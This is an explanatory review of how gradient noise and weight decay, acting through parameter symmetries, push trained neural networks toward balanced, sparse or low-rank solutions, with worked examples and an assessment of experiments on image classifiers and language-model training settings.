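# How strongly gradient noise and weight decay push large trained networks toward sparse and low-rank solutions

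## Background: symmetries, balance and collapse

Many different settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function. For example, doubling one weight and halving the weight it multiplies leaves the output the same for every input. Researchers call such a change a parameter symmetry. According to theory, the randomness of training and a common technique called weight decay both move a network along its symmetries, which can simplify it by switching neurons off, turning neurons into copies of one another, or making weight matrices act along fewer directions. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes "a strong implicit bias" that drives networks toward "much simpler subnetworks". Its theorems, and others like them, hold when training runs long enough, with enough noise or enough decay. Whether a network of practical size meets these conditions in a run of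 ordinary length is an empirical question.

### How training changes the weights

A network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed activation function, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is on an example, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Gradient descent does this by computing the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. It then moves the weights a small step against the gradient. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

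Computing the gradient on all the data at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample called a batch. The difference between the batch's gradient and the full gradient is the gradient noise. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and a higher learning rate increases the effect of the noise at each step. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) model the strength of the noise as η/(2S), where η is the learning rate and S is the batch size.

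Weight decay adds a second, simpler force. At each step every weight also shrinks by a small fraction:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient − ηλ × old weight

In plain SGD, weight decay is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The two differ in AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers (the architecture behind most language models). AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size but applies the decay separately, without that division. A typical value of λ is 0.1, which Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found in the published settings of GPT-3, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and the Vision Transformer.

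### Three kinds of symmetry

The simplest symmetry is rescaling. A unit that multiplies its input x by u and then by w computes uwx. Multiplying u by any positive number and dividing w by the same number leaves the output unchanged. For example, the unit multiplies x by 4 whether u = 4 and w = 1 or u = 8 and w = ½. The weights into and out of a neuron with the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, can be rescaled in the same way because doubling ReLU's input doubles its output. This symmetry does not hold for GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU common in transformers.

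Matrix factorisation generalises this. If a network uses two matrices only through their product W = AB, then for any invertible matrix M it can replace A by AM and B by M⁻¹B without changing W. For instance, if A is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, replacing it with the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and subtracting the second row of B from its first leaves the product unchanged. Attention layers, in which a transformer relates each token of a text to the others, contain two such products. The product of the query and key matrices determines how much weight each token gets, and the product of the value and output matrices determines what is passed along.

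Mirror symmetries are discrete, unlike the other two, which are continuous. A neuron that computes w·tanh(ux) gives the same output if u and w both change sign, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the sum passed to the next layer unchanged. This swap works for practically any activation, including the gated SwiGLU layers of current language models, for which *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) gives the algebra.

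### What stays constant without noise or decay

Rescaling has a consequence for training that takes two lines to derive. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the full data, and with no decay. Let the loss depend on u and w only through their product, and let g be its slope with respect to that product. Then

du/dt = −g·w and dw/dt = −g·u,

d(u² − w²)/dt = 2u(−g·w) − 2w(−g·u) = 0.

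So gradient flow conserves u² − w². A unit that starts at u = 4, w = 1 keeps u² − w² = 15. If the best product for the data is 2, gradient flow takes the unit to about u = 3.91 and w = 0.51. It cannot reach the balanced solution u = w = √2.

The matrix case works the same way, with a whole matrix of conserved numbers, AᵀA − BBᵀ, in place of one. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved which quantities gradient flow conserves in several building blocks, among them a single attention head, and Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, extended the list to attention with many heads and to the activations of recent models. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, gives a matching table of which pairs of matrices can trade scale exactly. Put together, their results for a transformer look like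 this (‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries):

| Part of the network | Exact trade of scale? | Conserved under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key, each head | Yes | QᵀQ − KᵀK |
| Query and key with rotary positions | Yes, but fewer other changes | ‖Q‖² − ‖K‖² for each pair of columns |
| Value and output, each head | Yes | VᵀV − OᵀO |
| ReLU layer | Yes, for each neuron | ‖incoming‖² − ‖outgoing‖² |
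| SwiGLU layer | Yes, between the "up" and "down" weights of each unit | ‖down‖² − ‖up‖² |
| GELU layer | No | Nothing |

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), now standard in language models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rules out most of the matrix changes M between queries and keys, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that each head's queries can still be multiplied by a constant if its keys are divided by the same constant. Where several query heads share one key, this rescaling is still possible for each group.

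Real training violates the assumptions behind these laws because it takes finite steps on noisy batches, usually with weight decay. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) worked out how each of these changes the conserved quantities, and counted 12,751 such quantities in a mid-sized image classifier, a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet.

Weight decay has the most predictable effect. Adding −λu and −λw to the two equations above changes the derivative of u² − w² from zero to −2λ(u² − w²), so the difference shrinks exponentially at a rate set by λ and the learning rate. Finite steps also shrink it. One SGD step on the product uw multiplies u² − w² by exactly 1 − η²g², where g is now the slope on the current batch. On full data, g goes to zero as training settles and the shrinking stops, but on random batches g keeps fluctuating, so the shrinking continues. This effect is slow because it is second order in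 the learning rate. Tran and colleagues trained Vision Transformers on ImageNet and small Qwen-3 models on WikiText-103 with SGD and found that the drift in the conserved quantities grew in proportion to η² times the number of steps.

Ziyin and colleagues proved that in larger models, gradient noise moves the weights toward a point where the noise on the two sides of the symmetry is equal, though the weights may still differ in size. Weight decay pushes them toward equal sizes, so when both act, the weights settle between the two points.

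Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In numerical checks on products of matrices, they found no conserved quantity except |u| − |w| when both factors are single numbers. AdamW can therefore change the balance of a language model's weights without noise or weight decay. This weakens the argument that a balanced transformer must have been balanced by one of them.

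### Mirrors that training cannot leave

Mirror symmetries instead make the slope of the loss zero at the mirror, in the direction that leads away from it. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) proves this in general, and the one-dimensional case shows why it holds. Let s be the signed distance of the weights from the mirror, where the sign gives the side they are on. For the sign flip of a neuron, the mirror is where its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. For a swap, it is where the two neurons are identical. The symmetry means that the loss f satisfies f(s) = f(−s), so the slope at −s is minus the slope at s. At s = 0, the slope must equal its own negative, so it is zero.

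This argument holds for each example separately, whatever the data, so it holds for every batch. On the mirror, the gradient across it and the noise in that gradient are both zero. Weight decay in that direction is proportional to s, so it is zero there too. Training that starts on the mirror therefore stays on it at any batch size or learning rate.

One can also check this directly for a neuron whose weights are all zero. The gradient on its incoming weights is zero because it passes through the outgoing weights, which are zero. The gradient on its outgoing weights is zero because it is proportional to the neuron's output, which is also zero. The activation therefore only has to map zero to zero, and exact sign symmetry is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues list ReLU, tanh, Swish and GELU among the activations that meet this condition. In a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, they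 count 1,024 such traps for single neurons and 261,632 for pairs of identical neurons. GELU layers have no rescaling symmetry and so nothing to balance, but they can still lose neurons like any other layer.

A trap matters only if training comes near it, and that depends on the curvature of the loss. At a small displacement s from the mirror, the loss is approximately f(0) − ½hs². When h is positive, the loss falls on both sides of the mirror, so the mirror point is a saddle even if it is a minimum in other directions. An L2 penalty adds ½λs², which makes the total f(0) + ½(λ − h)s². Once λ exceeds h, the mirror point becomes a minimum along s.

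By Ziyin's theorem, every mirror symmetry creates a set of weights that gradient steps cannot leave, and a strong enough L2 penalty puts every minimum of the loss on that set. This happens because the point halfway between two mirror images always has a smaller sum of squares than either. For example, the weights (3, 1) and their mirror image (1, 3) each have squares summing to 10, while the squares of their midpoint, (2, 2), sum to 8.

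The product unit shows how strong the penalty has to be. Suppose the data call for a product of y, so that the loss is ½(uw − y)² plus the penalty λ/2·(u² + w²). Setting u = w = a gives

½y² − (y − λ)a² + ½a⁴.

If λ is below y, the minimum is at a² = y − λ, so the product falls short of y by λ. If λ is above y, the minimum is at zero and the unit disappears. With λ = 0.1, a unit with y = 4 settles at a product of 3.9, while one with y = 0.05 disappears. A single weight v in place of the product settles at y/(1 + λ), which is 3.64 and 0.045 for the same two values of y, and no finite penalty takes it to zero. The textbook statement that an L2 penalty shrinks weights without making them sparse is therefore correct for a single weight but wrong for a product.

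The theorem guarantees that some penalty strength is sufficient, but not that 0.1 is sufficient for the neurons of a real network. The arithmetic above suggests that the penalty removes only what the data hardly support. AdamW's λ is also on a different scale from the λ in this example, because AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size. Kobayashi and colleagues show that the stationary points of AdamW match those of an L2 penalty only under simplifying assumptions, and even then the penalty strength is different.

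Gradient noise can take the place of the penalty. Chen and colleagues and Ziyin both derive that if the noise near the mirror is large enough relative to h, SGD moves toward the mirror even where moving away would lower the average loss. But noise doesn't act on every weight. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization* (2026) constructs a problem in which the sparse solution is best but some weights get no learning signal, and without explicit decay those weights remain substantial in size. A weight that gets no gradient from any example also gets no gradient noise, so only decay will remove it.

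### Balancing is not collapse

Both kinds of movement follow from symmetry, and papers on one often cite evidence for the other. They do very different things to a network. Take the unit with u = 4 and w = 1 again:

| Weights | Product | u² − w² | u² + w² | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 4, w = 1 | 4 | 15 | 17 | Starting point |
| u = 2, w = 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | None: the same function |
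| u = 0, w = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The unit is deleted |

Moving from the first row to the second is balancing. The sum of squares falls from 17 to 8 while the loss on the data stays the same, so nothing opposes weight decay and even a weak decay eventually balances the unit.
Collapse, the move from the second row to the third, lowers the sum of squares by another 8, but the unit no longer multiplies by 4. If fitting the data requires that factor, the gradient opposes the collapse at every step. How weakly the data support a unit determines whether it collapses but doesn't affect whether it balances. Because u² − w² = 0 holds in both the second and third rows, balance is not evidence that a network is simpler.

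A unit's output can also reach zero without the unit collapsing. Gradient flow from u = 4, w = 1 toward a product of zero ends at w = 0 and u = √15 ≈ 3.87. The gradient on w is proportional to u, so new data could make the output nonzero again at once. If both weights were zero, both gradients would be zero too, and no new data could change them.

*Learning the identity* (2026) gives an example with matrices, in which two layers with skip connections must together pass the input through unchanged. Without weight decay, noise that is equal in every direction leads to well-proportioned layers, where the first is a rotation or reflection and the second undoes it. Any rotation or reflection works equally well, and neither layer loses a direction. Adding weight decay removes this freedom and moves both layers toward the simplest solution, in which their weights are zero and the skip connections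 alone pass the input through.

Balance still affects training, because two networks that compute the same function can learn differently from then on. Kim took a partly trained language model with 124 million parameters and rescaled pairs of matrices in opposite directions, which barely changed the validation loss. But after training resumed, the final perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) was 3.78 points higher than in the untouched run. Periodic rebalancing brought it back to within 0.02 of that run. So a balanced model may well train better than an unbalanced one with the same number of working neurons.

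Balancing does help lead to collapse in one way. When u = w, the penalty λ/2·(u² + w²) equals λ|uw|, so a penalty on the squares becomes a penalty on the absolute value of the product. Absolute-value penalties are the standard way to make statistical models sparse because their pull toward zero stays constant as the product shrinks, whereas the pull of a squared penalty fades.

### Measuring rank and sparsity

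A matrix turns input vectors into output vectors, and its rank is the number of independent directions in the output. The outputs of a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 10 vary in only ten independent directions. The singular values give more detail than the rank. Any matrix rotates or reflects its input, stretches it along perpendicular axes, then rotates or reflects it again. The singular values are the amounts of stretch, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

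The product unit extends to a product of two matrices, AB. Reflecting one direction of the space between A and B flips the signs of a column of A and the matching row of B, which leaves AB unchanged. On the mirror, where the reflection changes nothing, that column and row are zero, so AB can use one direction fewer. Kobayashi and colleagues solved a two-layer linear network with an L2 penalty and standardised inputs, and found the same threshold as in the previous example. Each singular value of the unpenalised solution shrinks by λ, and those below λ become zero. When a single matrix replaces the product, all singular values shrink by the same factor and the rank does not change. In general, once A and B are balanced, the L2 penalty equals λ times the sum of the singular values of AB. This sum is called the nuclear norm, and statisticians penalise it to get low-rank solutions. Ziyin obtained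 low rank from noise alone, in a factorisation problem with 200 dimensions and no weight decay. Stronger gradient noise gave lower rank, and the effect disappeared when he removed the symmetry by adding a skip connection. This is good evidence that noise lowers the rank through the symmetry, though the problem is far smaller than a language model.

Trained matrices almost never have singular values of exactly zero, so their strict rank is nearly always full and therefore uninformative. Kobayashi and colleagues instead use a pseudo-rank, the fraction of the singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their sum. For example, if a matrix has singular values 10, 5, 4.5 and 0.5, the sum is 20 and the target is 19. The first three add up to 19.5, so the pseudo-rank is 3/4, although the strict rank is 4. A matrix with 100 equal singular values has a pseudo-rank of 0.95,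 the maximum for a matrix of that size. Pseudo-rank doesn't depend on overall scale, so weight decay can't lower it merely by shrinking every weight by the same factor. But a drop in pseudo-rank may mean only that the singular values have become less even, so it doesn't show that the matrix has lost a direction.

"Sparse" is a looser word still, and papers use it for at least these properties:

- Zero weights: individual entries of a matrix are zero, or small enough to delete. The neurons they belong to may all be in use.
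- Dead neurons: the neuron's output is zero for every input. Its weights can be large all the same, as when a strongly negative bias (a constant added to the weighted sum) keeps a ReLU neuron off.
- Rarely active neurons: the output is zero for most inputs and matters for a few. A neuron that responds only to chemical formulas is an example, and deleting it would damage the network.

The symmetries of an ordinary layer are relevant only to the second of these, and only to dead neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights have both gone to zero. They give no reason for individual weights to go to zero, because a single weight has no mirror symmetry of its own. Ziyin showed this with linear regression. When he trained the model directly with SGD, it never became sparse at any learning rate, but when he wrote each weight as a product of two, higher learning rates gave sparser solutions. The symmetries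 also don't predict that neurons will fire rarely. A neuron that fires on one input in a thousand can have incoming and outgoing weights of ordinary size and be far from any point that a mirror symmetry leaves unchanged.

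## Image classifiers trained for 100,000 to a million steps

The strongest published case that gradient noise causes collapse comes from two small image classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained in 2023 for up to a million steps. By the end, some layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. Chen and colleagues explain this with a theory in which noise pulls the weights toward values that a mirror symmetry leaves unchanged. The theory is sound for simple models, but weight decay was on in every run, so the experiments don't show how much of the collapse came from noise.

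### Why noise shrinks a small weight

Suppose each step multiplies a number by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average over many runs stays constant. But one step of each kind multiplies the number by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so 100 steps of a typical run multiply it by 0.75⁵⁰, which leaves less than a millionth of its starting value. The average stays constant only because a few rare runs reach enormous values.

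Gradient noise near a mirror has the same effect. The noise across the mirror is zero on the mirror itself, and close by it grows in proportion to the distance s. A large s therefore gets large random kicks and a small s gets small ones. Mathematicians call the continuous-time version of this process geometric Brownian motion:

ds = μs dt + σs dB,

where μ is the growth rate, σ is the strength of the noise and B is a continuous random walk. The logarithm of s follows

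d(log s) = (μ − σ²/2) dt + σ dB.

The term −σ²/2 appears because a percentage fall lowers the logarithm by more than an equal percentage rise raises it. A 10% rise adds 0.095 to the logarithm, while a 10% fall subtracts 0.105. If μ is below σ²/2, s goes to zero in practically every run, even if μ is positive and the average of s across runs keeps growing.

To apply this to SGD, let L be the average loss and let D be η/(2S) times the variance of the gradient across examples, where S is the batch size. Near the mirror, the slope of the loss is about L''(0)s and the variance of the noise is about D''(0)s². So μ is −L''(0) and σ² is D''(0), and training collapses onto the mirror if

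L''(0) + D''(0)/2 > 0.

The condition holds without any noise if the loss has a minimum at the mirror, because L''(0) is then positive. If the loss falls away on both sides, L''(0) is negative and the noise has to outweigh it. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles D, which doubles the downward curvature that noise can overcome.

Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a loss with two minima, at s = ±1.22, and a local maximum between them at zero. The formula gives a noise threshold of σ = 1.73 for this loss. They simulated 10,000 runs at each noise level. As the noise rose past roughly that threshold, the runs switched abruptly from settling near the minima to settling at zero.

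The formula is exact only in one dimension. In higher dimensions, a step at right angles to the line back to the mirror always increases the distance, so some of the noise pushes outward. If the noise is equally strong in k directions, the noise term in the drift of the logarithm changes from −σ²/2 to σ²(k − 2)/2, which is zero when k = 2 and positive when k is larger. Ramachandran and Sra (2026) conclude in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* that with such noise in two or more directions, the inward pull has to come from the slope of the loss or from weight decay.

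A neuron in the wider layers of VGG-16, one of the two classifiers, has 4,608 incoming weights, so noise alone can make it collapse only if the noise is concentrated in very few directions. That is possible because SGD noise is much stronger in some directions than others. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, lists "extreme anisotropy" among its defining features. Chen and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for collapse in many dimensions, but they did not measure its terms in the classifiers, and they leave applying it to arbitrary networks to future work. Even in their two-neuron toy network, raising the learning rate sped up merging only to a point, beyond which the neurons stopped merging.

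### How weak a signal noise can remove

The theory gives concrete numbers for a linear network with two layers, which learns a matrix as the product of two others. Each direction in the data has a signal s, which measures how strongly the inputs in that direction predict the outputs. Chen and colleagues make four assumptions:

- the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance
- the gradient noise comes from random errors in the labels, with variance ζ², along the same directions as the signal
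- the weights start out lined up with those directions
- the two layers start out balanced.

The last assumption is mild because the noise balances the layers by itself. Each step multiplies the difference between the squared weights by about 1 − η²ζ², the same rate derived earlier for a single product.

Under these assumptions, each direction trains independently. While its learned strength is small, the logarithm of that strength drifts at a rate of 2s − ηζ² per unit of time, where time is η times the number of steps. A direction therefore collapses if s is below ηζ²/2. Without noise, the network would eventually learn every direction with a positive signal.

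Take a weak direction with s = 0.03 and noise of ζ² = 1, at two learning rates:

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal needed to survive | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Drift of the logarithm per unit of time | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| Drift per step | −0.004 | +0.0005 |
| Typical steps for a factor of 1,000 | 1,700 to shrink | 13,800 to grow back |

The direction collapses at the higher learning rate (η = 0.1) and recovers at the lower one (η = 0.01), but undoing 10,000 steps at the higher rate takes about 80,000 steps at the lower one. A strong direction with s = 0.5 grows at both rates. So a network that trains for a long time at a high learning rate and then briefly at a low one will learn the strong directions and leave out the weak ones. If the weak ones mostly reflect chance patterns in the training data, leaving them out improves accuracy on new data.

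Individual runs vary a lot around these figures. At η = 0.1, the logarithm falls by an average of 6.9 over 1,700 steps, with a standard deviation of about 8. After 10,000 steps, the average fall is 40 and the standard deviation is 20, so the logarithm has fallen in about 98% of runs. Even in a model built to show collapse through noise, it therefore takes thousands of steps to happen reliably.

Chen and colleagues simulated such a network with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and a true matrix of rank 8. They trained it for 50,000 steps at a high learning rate, then 10,000 at a tenth of that rate. Averaged over 256 runs, more label noise gave lower test error, as did smaller batches when used instead of label noise. For a single neuron with a curved activation, the threshold is ηζ²/2 times the activation's slope at zero. GELU has a slope of ½ there, so overcoming the same signal takes twice as much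 noise variance as it would with a slope of 1.

In the linear model, weight decay adds −2λ to the drift, which raises the threshold from ηζ²/2 to λ + ηζ²/2. Chen and colleagues conjecture that, on average, the noise acts exactly like an L2 penalty with strength ηζ²/2. If so, a missing direction looks the same whether noise or decay removed it, and separating the two effects requires an experiment that changes one without the other.

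### Duplicate neurons in VGG-16 and ResNet-18

Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training photographs, with 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Both networks are convolutional, so each neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Chen and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in both networks because ReLU's rescaling symmetry may create other kinds of trap and would have made duplicates harder to identify. GELU has no rescaling symmetry, so balancing can't explain their results.

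They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest norm in the layer. (The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.) To find duplicates among the rest, they computed for each pair of neurons a and b

distance = 2‖a − b‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²),

where a and b contain both incoming and outgoing weights. The distance is 0 for identical neurons and about 2 for unrelated ones. Neurons within 0.1 of each other went into one group, and the number of groups is the number of independent neurons.

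Chen and colleagues describe this cutoff as a difference of 10% of the norms, but their formula uses squared lengths. Two neurons of equal norm can therefore count as identical when they differ by up to 32% of that norm, which is an angle of 18 degrees. Such neurons are similar, since unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, but they can be noticeably different from exact copies.

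Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and ResNet-18 for a million steps at 0.02. In some layers of each network, the distances between neurons stayed near 2 throughout. In others, a peak near 0 grew during training, and large groups of near-identical neurons formed. When they sorted the neurons by incoming weights alone, the outgoing weights fell into the same groups. This is a good check because the swap symmetry predicts this match and the sorting doesn't force it.

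Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of neurons doubles from 256 to 512. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as collapse removing surplus capacity. That fits the theory, since surplus neurons have little signal to keep them from collapsing, but it is equally consistent with weight decay causing the collapse.

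In ResNet-18 the fraction went up and down from one layer to the next. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. A neuron on a skip connection can disappear only if its weights go to zero in both layers that the connection joins. Only the ordinary condition applies to neurons inside a block, between the two ends of a skip connection. The hidden neurons of a transformer's feed-forward layers are also inside a block, so skip connections don't protect them from collapse.

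### Noise or weight decay

According to the paper's appendix, all the classifiers used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9. Over runs this long, even such a small decay is enough to remove a neuron that the data don't support. At a learning rate of 0.1, decay alone shrinks a weight to 37% of its value in 20,000 steps and to 0.7% in 100,000. At the lower rate of 0.02 used for ResNet-18, it shrinks a weight to less than 0.01% in a million steps. By the end of either run, the weight is far below the 10% cutoff for a vanished neuron. These figures leave out momentum, which carries each gradient's effect into later steps and, in the usual implementation, makes decay act about ten times faster.

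Weight decay also makes similar neurons more alike. If two neurons get nearly the same gradients, the gradients barely change the difference between their weights, and decay shrinks that difference as it shrinks individual weights.

The effect of the learning rate doesn't settle which force did the work, because a higher learning rate strengthens both. For instance, over 100,000 steps decay alone shrinks a weight to 61% at a learning rate of 0.01 and to 0.7% at 0.1. Chen and colleagues also varied the batch size and the share of wrong labels, which change the noise while leaving the total amount of decay alone:

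| Change | Gradient noise | Total decay over the run | Independent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | More | More | Usually fewer |
| Smaller batches | More | Same | No consistent pattern |
| More wrong labels | More | Same | Fewer |

The batch-size result fits the theory least well, because in the theory the strength of the noise depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. When batch size varied at a fixed learning rate of 0.02, the number of independent neurons changed differently from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because batches are drawn without replacement and images are randomly altered during training. Neither explains why the learning rate had a clear effect in the same set-up. Weight decay would explain the difference, because its effect depends on the learning rate and not on the batch size.

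The label experiment is better evidence for noise. Chen and colleagues randomly mislabeled a share of each batch, with new errors each time, and trained for a million steps at a fixed learning rate. More wrong labels left fewer independent neurons. However, wrong labels also make the average training target less distinct, which weakens the signal as well as strengthening the noise. Label noise persists where ordinary batch noise may not. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* points out that fresh label errors keep producing random gradients even when the loss on the true labels is zero. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) shows that with cross-entropy, the standard classifier loss, ordinary gradient noise and curvature both shrink as the loss becomes small. Weight decay does not shrink with them,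 so its relative influence should grow late in a run that fits its data well.

Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, isolated the noise more directly. They trained small ReLU networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with ordinary SGD, with only the noise part of each batch gradient, or with Gaussian noise applied to all weights. SGD noise alone produced about as many dead neurons as ordinary SGD, and Gaussian noise produced far fewer. This is probably because SGD noise stops once a neuron dies, while Gaussian noise keeps moving its weights and can revive it.

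They also found more dead neurons with smaller batches, as the noise theory predicts. Duplicates in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 did not follow this pattern. But a dead ReLU neuron can keep large weights, so this experiment shows that noise deactivates neurons, but not that it drives them to a mirror.

On this evidence, gradient noise probably contributed to the duplicates, but the amount is unknown. There was no control run of the same networks without weight decay. Full-batch training with weight decay would test the opposite case, in which there is decay but no gradient noise.

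### The gain from a later learning-rate drop

Practitioners have long known that training longer at a high learning rate can benefit a network even after its accuracy has stopped improving, though the benefit appears only after they lower the rate. Chen and colleagues propose that collapse explains this, because the long phase at a high rate pushes weakly supported neurons and directions toward zero and the later phase is too short for them to return, as in the linear example.

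To test this, they trained both networks at a learning rate of 0.1. The training loss and test accuracy were flat by 10,000 steps. They then lowered the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps and averaged the results over eight runs. Lowering the rate later gave higher final test accuracy, and the networks had fewer independent neurons by then. Collapse had therefore begun well before 100,000 steps.

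The explanation predicts both changes, but their occurring together doesn't show that one caused the other. The longer phase also included more weight decay and more training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gain disappears when something keeps the neurons distinct.

Other work suggests that noise is only part of the reason high learning rates help. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2022) compared ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01, at 0.001, and at 0.001 with each batch used ten times in a row. Ten small steps on the same batch add up to roughly one large step, so the repeats imitate the noise of the higher rate. Repeating batches closed some of the gap between the two rates, but the network trained at 0.01 was still more accurate. The rest of the gap must come from the size of the steps or something else that repeats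 don't reproduce. The experiment did not count neurons.

Large steps could also merge neurons without any noise. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) prove that one training step multiplies the distance between two interchangeable neurons by at least 1 − ηK, where η is the learning rate and K is roughly the largest curvature of the loss. Distinct neurons therefore can't become exactly identical if η is below 1/K, but they can if it is above, under full-batch gradient descent as well as SGD. They argue that real training tends to move into the range above 1/K, because the curvature rises until the steps are barely stable.

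Like weight decay, this gives a reason for the effect of the learning rate that doesn't depend on gradient noise. But the theorem is about exact merging. When ηK is 0.5, the bound allows the distance between neurons to halve at every step, so neurons could meet Chen and colleagues' cutoff at learning rates well below the threshold.

The length of the runs also limits how far the result generalizes. Chen and colleagues don't state their usual batch size. If it was 128, a common choice, the loss was flat after about 26 passes over the data, but VGG-16 trained for 256 passes (100,000 steps) and ResNet-18 for 2,560 (a million steps). The largest groups of duplicates therefore come from runs 10 to 100 times longer than it took to fit the data. A language model that sees each example about once has no comparable period of training after fitting its data.

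### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to directly replicate these neuron counts, successful or not, on the same networks or larger ones. Later papers test parts of the argument in smaller settings.

The closest work is by Ramachandran and Sra, who adapted the toy experiments and found that six units trained with label noise merged in stages, then separated again when the task changed. For trained networks they measured effective rank, a smooth count of a weight matrix's large singular values, because weights in real networks are rarely exactly zero. Their results on image benchmarks therefore show that singular values became more uneven, but not that neurons became copies of each other.

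Ramachandran and Sra also measured a version of the collapse condition in a small transformer trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). For pairs of neurons in its feed-forward layers, the condition held at 50 to 62% of the points they checked, and the pull was inward at 63 to 74%. This indicates a modest tendency to merge, occasionally interrupted by sudden instabilities. Weight decay is one of the terms in the condition, and they report that it also drove merging. They leave measurements at larger scale to future work.

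*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports experiments that continued training a network with cloned neurons. Adam failed to separate the clones, as expected from the symmetry argument, but dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, helped them to separate. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradients can do the same. Networks that use dropout can therefore escape these traps in a way that the theory for plain SGD does not cover. The symmetry also seems necessary for the simplification, since *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) cites work in which networks without the swap symmetry always learned full-rank representations.

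Near-copies can be almost as hard to separate as exact copies. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a network of two ReLU neurons. The network first learns a task that needs one neuron, which aligns the two, and then a task that needs both. Gradient flow separates the neurons on the second task, but SGD can fail to. Only inputs that activate one neuron and not the other push them apart, and these make up a share δ/π of the data, where δ is the angle between the neurons. If δ is tiny, SGD practically never draws such an input, and all other inputs move the neurons closer together. Larger batches are more likely to include one that separates them.

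In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the first task lasted 400,000 steps, with a batch size of 16 and λ = 0.05. All four runs then stayed stuck on the second task, while full gradient descent from the same starting point solved it. Weight decay had brought the neurons so close together by shrinking the angle between them exponentially during the first task, by a factor of about e²⁰, or 500 million. They show that without weight decay, the angle would shrink only in inverse proportion to training time.

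## How many decay times fit in a training run

Most language models get much less weight decay than the two neurons in Zhao and colleagues' simulation. One can calculate how fast decay and gradient noise each act on the product unit uw, and the decay calculation also works for any network whose training settings are public. By the end of training, decay alone would have shrunk a weight to about three quarters of its starting value in GPT-3, but to less than a thousandth in Llama 2 7B.

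### Two speeds for the product unit

One step of SGD with weight decay changes the unit's weights to

u′ = (1 − ηλ)u − ηgw and w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − ηgu,

where g is the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product. Squaring both and subtracting makes the terms with a single g cancel, which leaves

u′² − w′² = [(1 − ηλ)² − η²g²] × (u² − w²).

Each step therefore multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 2ηλ − η²g². The 2ηλ term comes from weight decay and the η²g² term from the gradient. Once the unit fits the data, only noise keeps the slope g from being zero. If g has variance v across single examples, it has variance v/S across batches of S examples, so noise shrinks the imbalance by a fraction of about η²v/S per step.

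For a small image classifier, plausible settings are η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and S = 128. With v = 1, the times needed to shrink the imbalance to 37% are:

| Force | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Decay alone | 1/(2ηλ) | 10,000 |
| Noise alone | S/(η²v) | 12,800 |
| Both | 1/(2ηλ + η²v/S) | 5,600 |

Noise and decay take similar numbers of steps here only because v is 1. If the loss is ½(uwx − y)² and the inputs x have a variance of 1, v at the best fit equals the variance of the errors in the labels. If the labels are typically off by 0.1 instead of 1, v is 0.01, and noise takes 1.28 million steps while decay still takes 10,000. At these settings, noise is faster than decay only if v is above 1.28.
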